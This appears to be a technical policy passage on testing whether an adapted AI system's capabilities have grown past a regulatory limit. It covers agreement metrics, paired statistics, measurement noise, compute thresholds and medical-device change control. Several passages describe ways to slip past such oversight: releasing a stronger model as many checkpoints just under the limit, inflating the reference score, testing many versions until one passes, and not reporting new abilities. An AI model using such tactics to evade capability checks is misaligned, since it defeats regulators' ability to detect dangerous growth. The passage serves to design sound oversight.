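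High agreement can hide a serious gain. A test might have 1,000 four-option questions, 50 of them very hard. The two versions give identical answers to the other 950, and 748 of those answers are right. On the hard questions, the original gets 12 right, about as many as by guessing. The altered model gets those 12 and another 33 right, and gives the same wrong answers as the original on the other five. The versions therefore agree on 96.7% of all questions, and κ is about 0.91. The average score rises by only 3.3 points, from 76.0% to 79.3%, while success on the hardest questions rises from 24% to 90%, which would count as a higher level in a capability profile. If those 50 questions were the only ones about advanced break-ins, a regulator who looked only at agreement and the average score would miss a serious gain in that ability.

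The frozen copy may have a κ below 1 when compared with itself. For example, a model might assign a probability of 0.7 to the right option of every four-option question and 0.1 to each of the others. Its observed agreement with itself is 0.49 + 0.03 = 0.52, and the expected agreement is also 0.52, so κ is zero. CAPA in its full form therefore depends on the models' confidence as well as their answers. Under a rule that treated every κ below 0.8 as evidence of a new model, this model would count as new even though it had not changed. Testers could address this by using the frozen copy's κ with itself as the baseline.

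CAPA also works best on multiple-choice questions. Goel and colleagues offer a version for other questions with exact answers, but Pacchiardi and colleagues note that nobody had tested it. Neither version suits a long task such as breaking into a network, where two successful attempts may share hardly any steps. Pacchiardi and colleagues accept that CAPA can reveal narrow changes that a profile misses, but they still recommend profiles because general-purpose models are defined by their range, and covering that range question by question would take an impractical number of benchmarks. In a breach test, low CAPA agreement could prompt a closer look at an update, but high agreement would not justify approving it.

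Goel and colleagues also found a bias that could affect the capability delta. They had nine language models grade free-text answers from other models, and the graders gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. A large Qwen grader marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct, but only 67% of those from a Llama model that had done better on the multiple-choice version. If a developer trains an adapted system on the grading model's output, the system may come to resemble its grader and score higher without becoming more capable. Fixed answer keys or human graders would avoid this.

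### Cheap proxies for a measured change

Running thousands of questions after every update is expensive, so Pacchiardi and colleagues also consider proxies that a developer can measure without testing the model. The proxies are the money or computation spent on a modification, the amount and variety of data, and the strength of the alteration, such as the number of weights that changed. They doubt that any one proxy will work for every method. For example, low-rank adaptation trains a small set of added weights and costs much less than full fine-tuning, so the same budget could produce a different amount of change. Adding skills to a model is also much harder than removing them.

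The Thomson project supports this caution, since the low-compute edit that produced Snowdon seems to have markedly damaged the model's use of citations. Thede and colleagues found that the damage depends heavily on the training method, which is another reason to doubt that data volume alone is enough.

Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore propose a separate study for each common method of alteration:

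1. Choose the quantities that describe the alteration.
2. Design experiments that vary those quantities systematically.
3. Apply the experiments to several models.
4. Measure the difference between each original model's capability profile and that of its altered version.
5. If the quantities predict the difference well enough, convert the limit on profile distance into a limit on the proxy.

Their example is quantisation, which stores a model's weights at lower numerical precision to save memory. Researchers would reduce the weights of models such as GPT-2 and LLaMA-7B to 8, 6 and 4 bits, and test whether the number of bits predicts the change in profile. These models are small and old, so regulators would need to repeat the work on current ones. The study outlines this protocol but reports no results.

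For a breach test, step 4 would have to use gains instead of L1. Quantisation mostly makes models worse, and a proxy could predict that damage perfectly without helping a regulator detect growth. Step 3 would also need several training runs at each setting. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning, notes that one checkpoint does not describe the next version that the same recipe will produce. With a single run per setting, researchers could mistake a lucky run for an effect of the recipe.

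A proxy would be more useful if it allowed a developer to promise in advance how far a model could change. The Act already has a similar rule for high-risk systems that keep learning in use, under which changes that the provider determined and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications. Pacchiardi and colleagues consider a comparable arrangement for general-purpose models, in which the developer would prove a bound on the change in behaviour for a given amount of fine-tuning. They know of no technique that can do this and doubt that one will appear soon. Training on new data is complicated, and in general nobody can guarantee the result before seeing the data. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* discusses a weaker promise, a failure rate for the versions that a recipe produces. That rate could help a regulator decide how often to test, but it allows for some versions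 to fail, so it could not replace a test of the version in use.

The Commission nevertheless adopted a proxy in its July 2025 guidelines. A company that modifies somebody else's general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. If the company can't know or estimate the original model's computation, fixed thresholds apply instead, as the law firm Slaughter and May explains in *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. For an original model with systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^24.

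Thomson indicates how much a model could improve without exceeding that limit. Burden and colleagues use a common estimate of training computation, six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. For 397 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens, this gives about 4.8 × 10^23 operations, roughly a seventh of the fixed value. Training on that scale contributed to Thomson's large gain on the Harvey legal benchmark. A computation threshold would be a poor way to detect growth in a particular skill, though it may be a reasonable way to decide who has to write the documentation.

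### The missing threshold

Pacchiardi and colleagues do not say how large the distance must be for a modified model to count as new. They regard this as a choice for policymakers, who would need data on how many modified models would count as new at each threshold. The companion study addresses a different question, which models are general-purpose, but it shows how much such counts can depend on the threshold. Of its 15 models, eight had an average level of at least 3.5, four at least 4.0, and one at least 4.5. Counts for a breach threshold could be just as sensitive if many updates produced gains of similar size.

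Later work has not supplied a numeric threshold either. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) includes a sample report on a fine-tuned model whose rate of recommending urgent care fell from 29.0% to 10.8%. The report lists the drop as evidence of a possible substantial modification, notes that the Act sets no numeric threshold, and leaves the decision to lawyers. The drop is a change in what the model tends to recommend rather than in what it can do, so it would not breach a limit on capability growth. Pacchiardi and colleagues had suggested that future work add such tendencies to the capability profile, and *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) addresses how to measure them. For a breach test, they belong in a separate profile.

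Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, rely less on a single number. They combine a computation threshold with "consequence scanning", in which assessors consider whether a modification introduces a new risk or worsens an existing one. This could catch a modification that uses little computation but adds a dangerous skill, provided the assessors think of that skill. Hacker and Holweg also see value in keeping the base version of the model. If a modified model produces something harmful, testers can run the same prompts on the base version to see whether it had the same fault. They want the base version mainly for deciding who is responsible, but a developer that kept it would also have the reference that a breach test needs.

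## Two checkpoints on one benchmark: measurement noise worked through

Testers can compare an adapted model with a frozen reference checkpoint, but two test scores can differ by a few points even when the same model produced both. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) noted that developers usually highlight the best score without necessarily checking whether luck could explain the lead, and showed how to apply statistical methods long used in other sciences. Researchers have since measured this noise and often found it to be as large as a plausible breach threshold.

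In an invented example, testers give the frozen reference checkpoint and the adapted system the same 1,000 questions. The reference gets 600 right and the adapted system gets 630, so the capability delta is 3 percentage points, equal to the breach threshold.

### Comparing averages and comparing answers

The 1,000 questions are a sample of all the questions that testers could have asked about the skill. The standard error is the typical size of the error that comes from using a sample. For a score *p* on *n* questions it is √(p(1 − p)/n), or about 1.5 points for each version here. If the testers know only the two averages, they combine the two errors:

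SE(unpaired) = √(0.60 × 0.40/1,000 + 0.63 × 0.37/1,000) ≈ 2.2 points.

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from −1.3 to 7.3 points. Because it includes zero, the testers can't rule out that the system gained nothing.

This calculation ignores the fact that both versions answered the same questions. A paired comparison goes through the results question by question.

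| | Adapted system right | Adapted system wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reference right | 550 | 50 |
| Reference wrong | 80 | 320 |

The testers give each question a value of +1 if only the adapted system got it right, −1 if only the reference did, and 0 otherwise. The average is still 0.03, but the variance is now the share of disagreements minus the square of the average:

SE(paired) = √((0.13 − 0.03²)/1,000) ≈ 1.1 points.

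The interval shrinks to between 0.8 and 5.2 points and no longer includes zero. Without pairing, the testers would have needed about 3,700 questions for the same precision. Pairing can also save grading work. As *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) points out, two versions that give the same answer must get the same mark, so human graders need to look only at the answers that differ. The marks may not match if they depend on something besides the answer, such as a judge model's verdict.

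The benefit of pairing depends on how often the versions disagree, which was 13% in the invented case. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, collected 1,707 comparisons between compressed models and their originals and found a median disagreement of 12%. In the middle half of the comparisons, disagreement ranged from 6.4% to 22.5%, which would put the standard error in the invented case between 0.8 and 1.5 points. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of different models and gave a less favourable rule of thumb, that the paired standard error of the difference is roughly the standard error of one model's score. By that rule, the interval would run from about 0 to 6 points, and the gain would be of borderline statistical significance. An adapted system probably resembles its reference more than two unrelated models resemble each other,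 but testers should count the disagreements rather than assume a figure.

### Who has to prove what

The estimated gain of 3 points equals the threshold, so the verdict again depends on who bears the burden of proof. The system passes if the overseer must prove a breach, because the lower bound of 0.8 is below 3, and fails if the operator must prove compliance, because the upper bound of 5.2 is above 3. A rule that used only the estimate would not need to assign the burden of proof, but it would pass a system whose true gain was at the threshold only about half the time.

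Only one end of the interval matters to each party, so a rule would probably allow a one-sided error rate of 5%, which corresponds to 1.645 standard errors instead of 1.96. To prove its case, the overseer would then need a measured gain above about 4.9 points, and the operator would need one below about 1.1. If the gain fell between those values, the outcome would depend on which party had the burden of proof. A test with 4,000 questions would narrow that range to 2.1–3.9 points.

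If the overseer has the burden of proving a breach, a noisy test helps the operator, who then has no reason to pay for a better one. Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, show this for losses in performance instead of gains. They simulated an update whose performance fell by slightly more than a set tolerance in one of 32 categories, with 512 examples in each. A rule that released the update unless the test detected harm let it through in 99.7% of trials. A rule that required evidence of safety in every category let it through in 2.6%, and a rule based on the estimates alone did so in about 41%.

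The first rule failed partly because it corrected for the number of categories. Testing 32 categories for harm will turn up some by chance, so the rule demanded stronger evidence in each one. This made it even easier for the harmful update to pass. With only one category, its pass rate was 92.7%. The rule that required evidence of safety needed no such correction, because the update had to pass in every category. The same difference would apply to a breach rule that covered several restricted skills.

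Putting the burden of proof on the operator can also cause a system that has gained no ability to fail. Suppose such a system's answers vary enough that it disagrees with the reference on 13% of questions. With 1,000 questions and a 3-point threshold, the operator would fail to prove compliance about 16% of the time. If the rule covered four skills with a separate test for each, the system would fail at least one test about half the time. Zhang and colleagues had this problem in a small digit-recognition experiment, where their procedure kept the old model in every run because it had too little data to approve a new one.

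A rule could also allow a third verdict. Zhou, Xie and Liu (2026), in *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates*, describe a procedure that collects human labels until it can classify an update as an improvement, a decline or a change within a tolerance. For a breach test, this would mean asking more questions whenever the result was unclear. The rule would still have to specify whether the system could stay in use in the meantime, and what would happen if the testers ran out of questions.

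### The smallest gain the test can find

Before running a test, a regulator can work out what it is able to detect. The minimum detectable gain is the smallest true gain that the test would find with a stated probability, here 80%. For the invented case it follows in two steps:

1. To keep false alarms at 5%, the testers report a gain only if the estimate is more than 1.645 standard errors above zero, or about 1.9 points.
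2. Estimates scatter around the true gain. For 80% of them to fall above 1.9 points, the true gain has to be a further 0.84 standard errors higher, or about 1.0 point.

The minimum detectable gain is therefore

(1.645 + 0.84) × 1.14 ≈ 2.8 points.

The standard error falls with the square root of the number of questions, so halving the minimum detectable gain takes four times as many questions. The table assumes the same scores and disagreement rate as the invented case.

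| Questions | Paired standard error | Minimum detectable gain, paired | Minimum detectable gain, unpaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.6 | 8.9 | 17.1 |
| 500 | 1.6 | 4.0 | 7.6 |
| 1,000 | 1.1 | 2.8 | 5.4 |
| 4,000 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 2.7 |
| 10,000 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.7 |

Miller's own example, which assumes somewhat less variance and a two-sided test, gives a similar figure of 969 questions to detect a gap of 3 points. Miller suggests that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000 questions. Many have fewer, including SWE-bench Verified, the coding benchmark that OpenAI audited, which has 500 tasks.

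These figures are for detecting any gain above zero. Proving that a gain exceeds a threshold is harder, because the margin for noise is added to the threshold instead of to zero. With 1,000 questions and a threshold of 3 points, the overseer has an 80% chance of proving a breach only if the true gain is about 5.8 points. A system that had gained 4 points would usually pass. A regulator who wants to catch gains of 3 points therefore has to set a lower threshold, use a much larger test or put the burden of proof on the operator.

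An operator who has to prove compliance can use the same kind of calculation. Singh estimates how many questions a developer needs to show that a compressed model is within a given margin of the original. If the two models are equally good and disagree at a typical rate, the developer needs 1,855 questions for an 80% chance of showing that they are within 2 points of each other. On the academic test MMLU, the requirement is 2,164 questions for a 2-point margin and 8,656 for a 1-point margin. Singh also audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as the original, and none had stated a margin in advance.

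### Fifty-two tests a year

A system that keeps learning needs more than one test. If testers run an independent test every week and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in a year is

1 − 0.95⁵² ≈ 93%,

even if the system never improves. On average there would be 2.6 false alarms a year, and each could trigger a halt or a rollback.

If the testers used the same 1,000 questions each week, the tests would not be fully independent, because the error that comes from which questions are in the sample would repeat. The chance of any false alarm would then be lower than 93%, but an unlucky set of questions could cause false alarms week after week. An overseer might take the repeated alarms as confirmation, though they would add little new evidence.

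The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of tests. Each weekly test then has a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%, which keeps the rate for the year below 5%. But the minimum detectable gain in the invented case rises from 2.8 to about 4.5 points. A true gain of 2.8 points, which a single uncorrected test would detect 80% of the time, would trigger an alarm in only about 27% of weeks. Restoring the original sensitivity would take about 2,500 questions a week.

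Another option is to count an alarm only when a second test with new questions confirms it. An unchanged system would then have a 0.25% chance of a false alarm each week and about a 12% chance over a year. A true gain of 2.8 points would trigger both tests 64% of the time. This takes less testing than running a larger test every week, since most weeks need only the first test.

Sequential tests take a different approach and let testers check the evidence as often as they like. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, explains the idea as a bet against the hypothesis that nothing has changed. Imagine a bettor who starts with £1. Each time the two versions disagree on a question, the bettor stakes a fifth of the money at even odds that the adapted system was the one that got it right. If the system has not improved, the game is fair or worse, and the chance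 that the bettor ever reaches £20 is at most 5%, however long the game goes on. Reaching £20 is therefore the signal to raise an alarm. In the invented case, the bettor wins 80 times and loses 50 times, which gives

1.2⁸⁰ × 0.8⁵⁰ ≈ 31.

So this test also detects the gain, but by a smaller margin. In an ordinary paired test on the same data, chance alone would produce such a result only about 0.4% of the time. If the score had been 75 to 55, a gain of 2 points, the ordinary test would still have flagged it, but the bettor would have had only about £4 and would have needed more questions.

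In weekly monitoring, a bettor who keeps playing against an unchanged system soon loses nearly everything, and has almost nothing left to bet if the system improves in the autumn. One solution is to split the first £1 into 52 equal parts and add one to the bets each week. The part added in the week of the gain must then grow about a thousandfold to raise an alarm, which would take two or three weeks at 80 wins to 50 losses a week. The bets also need new questions each week, because repeated ones would not give independent evidence.

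*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) deals with systems that test their own updates and keep the ones that pass. It notes that guarding against even one false acceptance can block useful updates, and proposes limiting the expected share of accepted updates that do unacceptable harm. A breach rule could similarly limit the share of alarms that are false instead of trying to prevent every false alarm. That seems reasonable when an alarm leads only to a second test, but less so when it leads to a fine.

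A stricter test also leads developers to reject more real improvements. In the data sets that *BRIDGE* (2026) examines, 34% to 57% of the updates that passed a naive test had improved by no more than a small margin. The stricter BRIDGE procedure accepted far fewer of these updates, but it also accepted only 34% to 80% as many of the larger improvements as the naive test did. An overseer whose test missed a similar share would overlook real growth, including small gains that add up over many updates.

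Repeated testing also gives a developer more chances to pass by luck. Zhang and colleagues simulated a search through 100 versions of a model, all slightly outside the tolerance. With every version tested on the same data, at least one passed in 97.5% of trials without a correction and in 3.0% with one. A developer under a breach rule could test many versions and deploy one that happened to score low. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) proposes a defence for agents that reuse a benchmark. The agent learns only whether each update passed, not its score, and the permitted error covers every sequence of decisions that could follow. An overseer could give developers the same limited feedback.

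### Noise in repeated runs

So far the arithmetic has treated each answer as fixed, but a language model may answer the same question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran three coding models in two scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified, ten times per configuration. For each agent, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. The typical standard deviation was 1.5 points, so if testers ran one agent twice, the second score would be at least 3 points higher about 8% of the time. An unchanged system tested this way every week would reach a 3-point threshold about four times a year.

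Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next word, did not solve the problem. Even at zero, where the model should always pick the most likely word, small differences in how the hardware rounds numbers and groups requests were enough to change an answer. In one example, two runs of the same model produced 93 identical tokens before one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run then put its fix in the wrong place and failed, while the second succeeded. Changing the temperature can also change the ability that testers are measuring. One model solved 31.4% of the tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero.

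A better remedy is to run each version several times and average the results. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, at typical noise, an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference requires 2 runs of each agent, while a 2-point difference requires 9 and a 1-point difference requires 36. These figures account only for randomness in the answers on these 500 tasks, not for whether a different 500 tasks would have given the same result.

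Wang separates the two sources of error. Prediction noise comes from the variation in a model's answers, and averaging reduces it. Data noise comes from the choice of questions, and only more questions reduce it. In the invented case, suppose that each version disagrees with itself on 10% of questions when it answers them twice. Prediction noise then accounts for 0.10 of the variance of 0.129, and data noise for the remaining 0.029. If both versions answer each question ten times, the standard error is

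√((0.029 + 0.10/10)/1,000) ≈ 0.6 points,

and the minimum detectable gain falls from 2.8 to about 1.6 points. That takes 20,000 answers. Asking about 3,300 different questions once would achieve the same with 6,600 answers, so repetition makes sense mainly when good questions are scarce, as they probably are for skills like cyberattack.

Averaging several answers to each question may help more in a breach test than in most comparisons, because both versions come from the same starting point. Wang examined two training runs that began from one checkpoint and found that data noise on SWE-bench Verified was about a sixth of prediction noise. Averaging 36 answers to each question would cut the total error to about a quarter of its original size.

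### Related questions and small tests

The formulas also assume that the questions are independent. Benchmarks often contain groups of related questions, such as several about one passage of text, and a system that misreads the passage may get them all wrong. On the reading test DROP, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times what the simple formula gave. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect on maths problems made from templates. The standard deviation of a model's score on 100 problems was 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten. With ten templates, the usual 95% intervals contained the right value only 51% of the time. The effect was milder on SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks come from 12 software projects. Picking 40 tasks from two projects instead of at random raised the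 standard deviation from 7.1 to 9.0 points.

Those figures are all for one model's score. Pairing should remove part of the effect, since both versions will tend to do badly on the same passages. But adaptation can also create groups, because an agent that has spent a month on one company's software may have improved at every task that resembles it. The standard correction multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of questions in each group and ρ is the correlation within groups. If the 1,000 questions in the invented case came in groups of ten, and the changes within a group had a correlation of only 0.1, the standard error would rise to 1.6 points and the interval, now −0.1 to 6.1, would include zero again.

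Tests of advanced skills also tend to be small, because each task takes a lot of work to write. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) show that the usual formulas give intervals that are too narrow when there are fewer than a few hundred questions. In their simulations with 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true score 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time. The formulas fail completely at scores of 0% or 100%. If a system fails all of 20 break-in tasks, its estimated standard error is zero, which implies certainty that it could never succeed. Yet a system that succeeds 14% of the time would fail all 20 tasks in about 5% of tests. Bowyer and colleagues recommend intervals that avoid this problem, such as the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one. This matters particularly for a frozen copy, since a modest system may well score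 zero on the hardest tasks.

### Hardware limits and test software

Agents add another source of error because they work on a real computer. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, engineers ran the same Claude model on the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six limits on memory and processing power. The score was 6 points higher with no limits than with the strictest ones. Under the strictest limits, 5.8% of tasks failed because of infrastructure faults, often because the system shut down a task that briefly used too much memory. Tripling the limits cut this to 2.1% without a clear change in the score. Beyond that point, the extra resources also let the agent solve tasks it could not solve before. The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points.

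Running both versions on identical hardware cancels the part of the hardware's effect on scores that they share, but some of the effect may remain. On one statistical task, Anthropic saw some models start by installing a large set of software libraries, which used up all the memory under tight limits. Others wrote the mathematics themselves and needed far less memory. If an agent had learned to rely on the large libraries since approval, its measured gain would depend on the testers' memory limit. The testers could check for this by running both versions under two limits.

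The software around the test can have much larger effects. Devstral-2, one of the models that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, solved 63.5% of tasks in one scaffold and 34.9% in the other. Singh rescored one model's answers to a set of school maths problems, changing only the filter that extracts the final answer from the text, and the score rose from 23.2% to 56.6%. An adapted system that had only learned to state its answers in the format the filter expected could therefore appear to have made a very large gain. Asking more questions would not reduce this error, because it affects every question of that type in the same way. Unequal elicitation also causes errors that more questions would not reduce.

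### Why the frozen copy has to run again

Rerunning the reference alongside every later version takes more compute than storing its score at approval, but the conditions of an agent test are hard to reproduce a year later. Anthropic's engineers noticed that scores seemed to vary with the time of day, probably because their model responded more slowly when traffic was heavy, though they did not measure this formally. They advise scepticism about differences of less than 3 points unless the two setups are documented and matched.

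Benchmarks change too. Version 2.1 of Terminal-Bench (2026) corrected 28 tasks, and agents then solved some that none had solved before. Sometimes developers run only part of a benchmark. According to Epoch AI's *why benchmarking is hard*, OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified for two of its models because of technical problems. The 23 missing tasks are 4.6% of the benchmark, so including them in a later test could change the score by more than a 3-point threshold.

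Even if nothing else changed, an old score would include the random error of a single run. If the reference scored 1.5 points too low at approval, every later comparison would overstate the gain by 1.5 points, no matter how carefully testers measured the adapted system. A developer could also exploit this noise by running the reference ten times and submitting only the best score. At the noise level Bjarnason and colleagues measured, this would raise the reference score by about 2.3 points on average and allow that much extra growth.

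It is therefore best to run both versions in the same period, on the same machines and in mixed order. The testers should also run the reference a second time and compare the two runs. The average difference should be close to zero, and if it isn't, something is wrong with the setup. It also helps to count the individual answers that change between the two runs. *Where Did the Update Go?* (2026) treats a model's disagreement with itself as a floor that limits what anyone can certify about a change.

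After ten weeks of repeated runs, the testers would have ten sets of answers from the same frozen copy. If they checked for drift and found none, they could average these sets. Under the earlier assumptions about prediction noise, averaging would lower the minimum detectable gain from 2.8 to about 2.3 points, even if the adapted system answered each question only once.

Some benchmark changes don't require a new run. From version 4.0, Terminal-Bench's version numbers indicate whether old results can be reused. If the first number changes, the tasks or the agent's resources have changed, and users need to run their agents again. A change in the second number affects only the grading, so users can regrade the saved work. If only the third number changes, as with a correction to the documentation, the old scores remain valid. A breach rule could make the same distinction if the developer had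 kept the reference checkpoint's full answers and not just its score.

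## Medical software that keeps learning: how small permitted changes add up

An overseer could compare each update with the version it replaces instead of keeping an old copy. Medical regulators and statisticians have studied this shortcut because makers of diagnostic software also want to improve their products after approval. The regulators and statisticians worry that the software will get worse, whereas a breach test is meant to detect a system that gets better. In both cases, a rule permits small changes, and somebody has to stop them from adding up to a large one.

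### From locked algorithms to change control plans

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medical devices, described the problem in a 2019 discussion paper, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*. A locked algorithm does not change with use, so it always gives the same result for the same input. An adaptive algorithm changes its behaviour through a defined learning process, so the same scan might get different readings in March and June.

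Until then, the FDA had typically approved only locked algorithms, and makers were likely to need another review before changing one. Software that learned every week might have needed a weekly review. The FDA suggested reviewing the maker's plan for future changes along with the device, but said it might need new legal powers. Congress provided them in December 2022, according to Innolitics' *2024 FDA Guidance* (2024). The FDA then issued draft guidance in 2023, a final version in December 2024 and the current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), in August 2025.

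A predetermined change control plan has three parts:

- The description of modifications lists the specific changes that the maker intends. It states whether software or people will carry them out, whether they will reach every device or only some, and how often.
- The modification protocol explains how the maker will manage data, retrain the model, test its performance and release the update. It includes pass marks set in advance.
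- The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of each change, both alone and in combination with the others.

If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without applying again. An update that misses its pass mark stays out of the device, unless the maker finds that the failure was unrelated to the plan. Changes must also stay within the device's intended use. The Australian regulator, the TGA, has drafted similar guidance, which excludes open-ended changes such as "future improvements". A list of permitted changes would be hard to use in a breach rule for a general-purpose assistant, because the developer can't name in advance everything that the assistant might learn.

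The FDA's guidance is more useful on the choice of reference. It recommends that makers test each newly modified device against both the original device and the previous modified version. In the impact assessment, makers should also compare each planned change with the original device and describe the cumulative effect of all the changes.

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is an intensive-care monitor that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The plan allows the maker to retrain it to reduce false alarms, as long as its sensitivity (the share of real cases it catches) stays within a set margin of the original's. In one scenario, retraining leaves false alarms and sensitivity unchanged, but the maker notices that the model can now predict instability before it begins. The maker wants to advertise this ability but needs a new application to do so, because the plan included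 no method for testing predictions.

The capability delta was zero on the two planned measures even though the monitor had gained a new ability. The regulator would find out about the ability because the maker wanted to sell it. Under a breach rule, an operator who noticed an unplanned ability would have a reason not to report it, so testers would have to search for such gains.

### How every update can pass while the software gets worse

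Drug developers often run non-inferiority trials, which aim to show that a new treatment is not worse than an existing one by more than a set margin. If each trial compares the new drug with the most recently approved one, quality can decline over a series of successful trials, a problem statisticians call bio-creep. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2021) investigated whether automatic approval of software updates would have the same problem in *Approval policies for modifications to machine learning-based software as a medical device*. They considered the risk greater for software because makers can change it much more quickly and easily than a drug.

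They call an update from version *f* to version *g* acceptable if, for every performance measure *k*,

m(k,g) ≥ m(k,f) − ε(k),

and if *g* is better than *f* on at least one measure. Here m(k,f) is the score of version *f* on measure *k*, and ε(k) is the margin. The simulations used two measures, sensitivity and specificity (the share of healthy people that a test correctly clears), with a margin of 5 percentage points for each.

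This definition allows a maker to accept a small loss on one measure for a gain on the other, which may be sensible. But suppose one update lowers sensitivity by 2.5 points and raises specificity by 1.25, and the next lowers specificity by 2.5 points and raises sensitivity by 1.25. Each update is acceptable compared with the version before it, yet together they leave the software 1.25 points worse on both measures. If this pattern continues, the software is 5 points worse on both after eight updates and 12.5 points worse after twenty.

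Feng and colleagues compared six approval policies:

| Policy | What an update has to show |
|---|---|
| Blind | Nothing, since every update is approved |
| Reset | That it is acceptable compared with the current version |
| Baseline | That it is acceptable compared with the first version |
| BAC | That it is acceptable compared with every version approved so far, under a limit on the number of bad approvals |
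| BABR | The same, under a limit that loosens when the software has clearly improved |
| Fixed | Nothing, since the first version stays in use |

Reset and Baseline allow a 5% error rate in each test and set no limit on errors over time. BAC and BABR are named after the error rates they control. Both count an approval as bad if the new version is unacceptable compared with *any* version approved earlier, so slow decline counts as an error even when each step looks harmless.

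The bad approval count (BAC) is the expected number of bad approvals in a recent window. In the simulations, the window was 15 steps and the limit was 0.2, which keeps the chance of any bad approval in the window at or below 20%. If the maker proposes an update at every step, this limit allows an average error rate of only a little over 1% per update.

The other error rate, bad approval and benchmark ratios (BABR), takes account of progress. A benchmark is a version that the policy has declared better than the previous benchmark, with no margin for losses. The two ratios are

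bad approval ratio = bad approvals / (1 + new benchmarks),

bad benchmark ratio = wrongly declared benchmarks / (1 + new benchmarks).

The BABR policy limits a modified version of each ratio, the expected numerator divided by the expected denominator. With a limit of 0.2, it allows 0.2 expected bad approvals if no new benchmarks are expected in the window, and 0.8 if three are. Feng and colleagues divided by benchmarks instead of approvals because a maker could inflate the number of approvals by switching back and forth between two versions that are each an acceptable replacement for the other.

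### What the simulations found

Feng and colleagues ran five simulations of software that sorts patients into two groups. Each tested a different pattern of proposed updates:

| Proposed updates | Result |
|---|---|
| Alternating losses of 2.5 points and gains of 1.25, as above | Reset consistently allowed bio-creep, and both measures ended significantly below their starting levels. BAC and BABR controlled it. |
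| Improvement for 15 steps, then alternating declines and improvements of ten steps each | Baseline made the most errors and had the worst average performance, much like Blind. Reset had the best average performance. |
| The same model retrained on a growing set of data | Blind approved improvements fastest. The other policies, apart from Fixed, performed about equally well. |
| A gain of 4 points on both measures with every update | Blind was fastest, followed by Baseline and Reset. The final versions under BABR and Reset differed by 4 points on average. |
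| Performance that rises and falls in waves | BAC and BABR controlled errors if versions kept their relative order, but did poorly if the order changed. |

Baseline, which compares each update with a fixed version, failed in the simulation of alternating declines and improvements because the software had become much better than that version. For example, if sensitivity started at 80% and rose to 90%, Baseline with a margin of 5 points would then accept a decline to 75%, which is below the starting level.

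Also comparing each version with the last one, as the FDA recommends, would not fully solve this. If sensitivity fell from its 90% peak in steps of 3 points, the versions at 87%, 84%, 81% and 78% would all be within 5 points of both their predecessor and the original. If each new version were compared with every approved version, the 84% version would fail because it is 6 points below the peak. A maker could also prevent the decline by setting a stricter pass mark, since the FDA doesn't set one margin for all devices.

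These results show that bio-creep can happen, but not how often it would happen in hospitals. Feng and colleagues designed the first simulation to cause it, and they acknowledge that a maker is unlikely to submit only bad updates. Stricter approval would also make patients wait longer for improvements. In the simulation with large gains, the 4-point difference between BABR and Reset equaled the improvement from one whole update.

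### The same arithmetic for growth

Feng and colleagues studied decline, so applying their reasoning to growth in an AI system's abilities is an inference, not one of their findings, though it needs only simple arithmetic. Suppose a rule limits growth to 2 points and each update adds 1.5.

| Update | Gain over the previous version | Gain over the frozen copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
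| 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 6.0 |
| 12 | 1.5 | 18.0 |

If testers compare each update with its predecessor, the system can gain 18 points over twelve updates without breaching the limit. If they compare each update with the frozen copy, the second one breaches it. A developer could deliberately exploit the first method by training a much stronger system and releasing it as twelve intermediate checkpoints, each just inside the limit.

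A fixed reference also makes slow growth easier to detect, because the gain accumulates. Suppose an overseer must prove, with a 5% error rate, that the gain exceeds 2 points on a 1,000-question test where the two versions disagree on 13% of questions. The overseer would succeed about 22% of the time after the second update, 71% after the third and 97% after the fourth. A comparison with the previous version would find a breach only about 2% of the time, regardless of the number of earlier updates. The real advantage is probably smaller, because a system that has changed a lot will disagree with the frozen copy more often. If disagreement rose to 25% by the fourth update, the chance of proving the breach would be about 82%.

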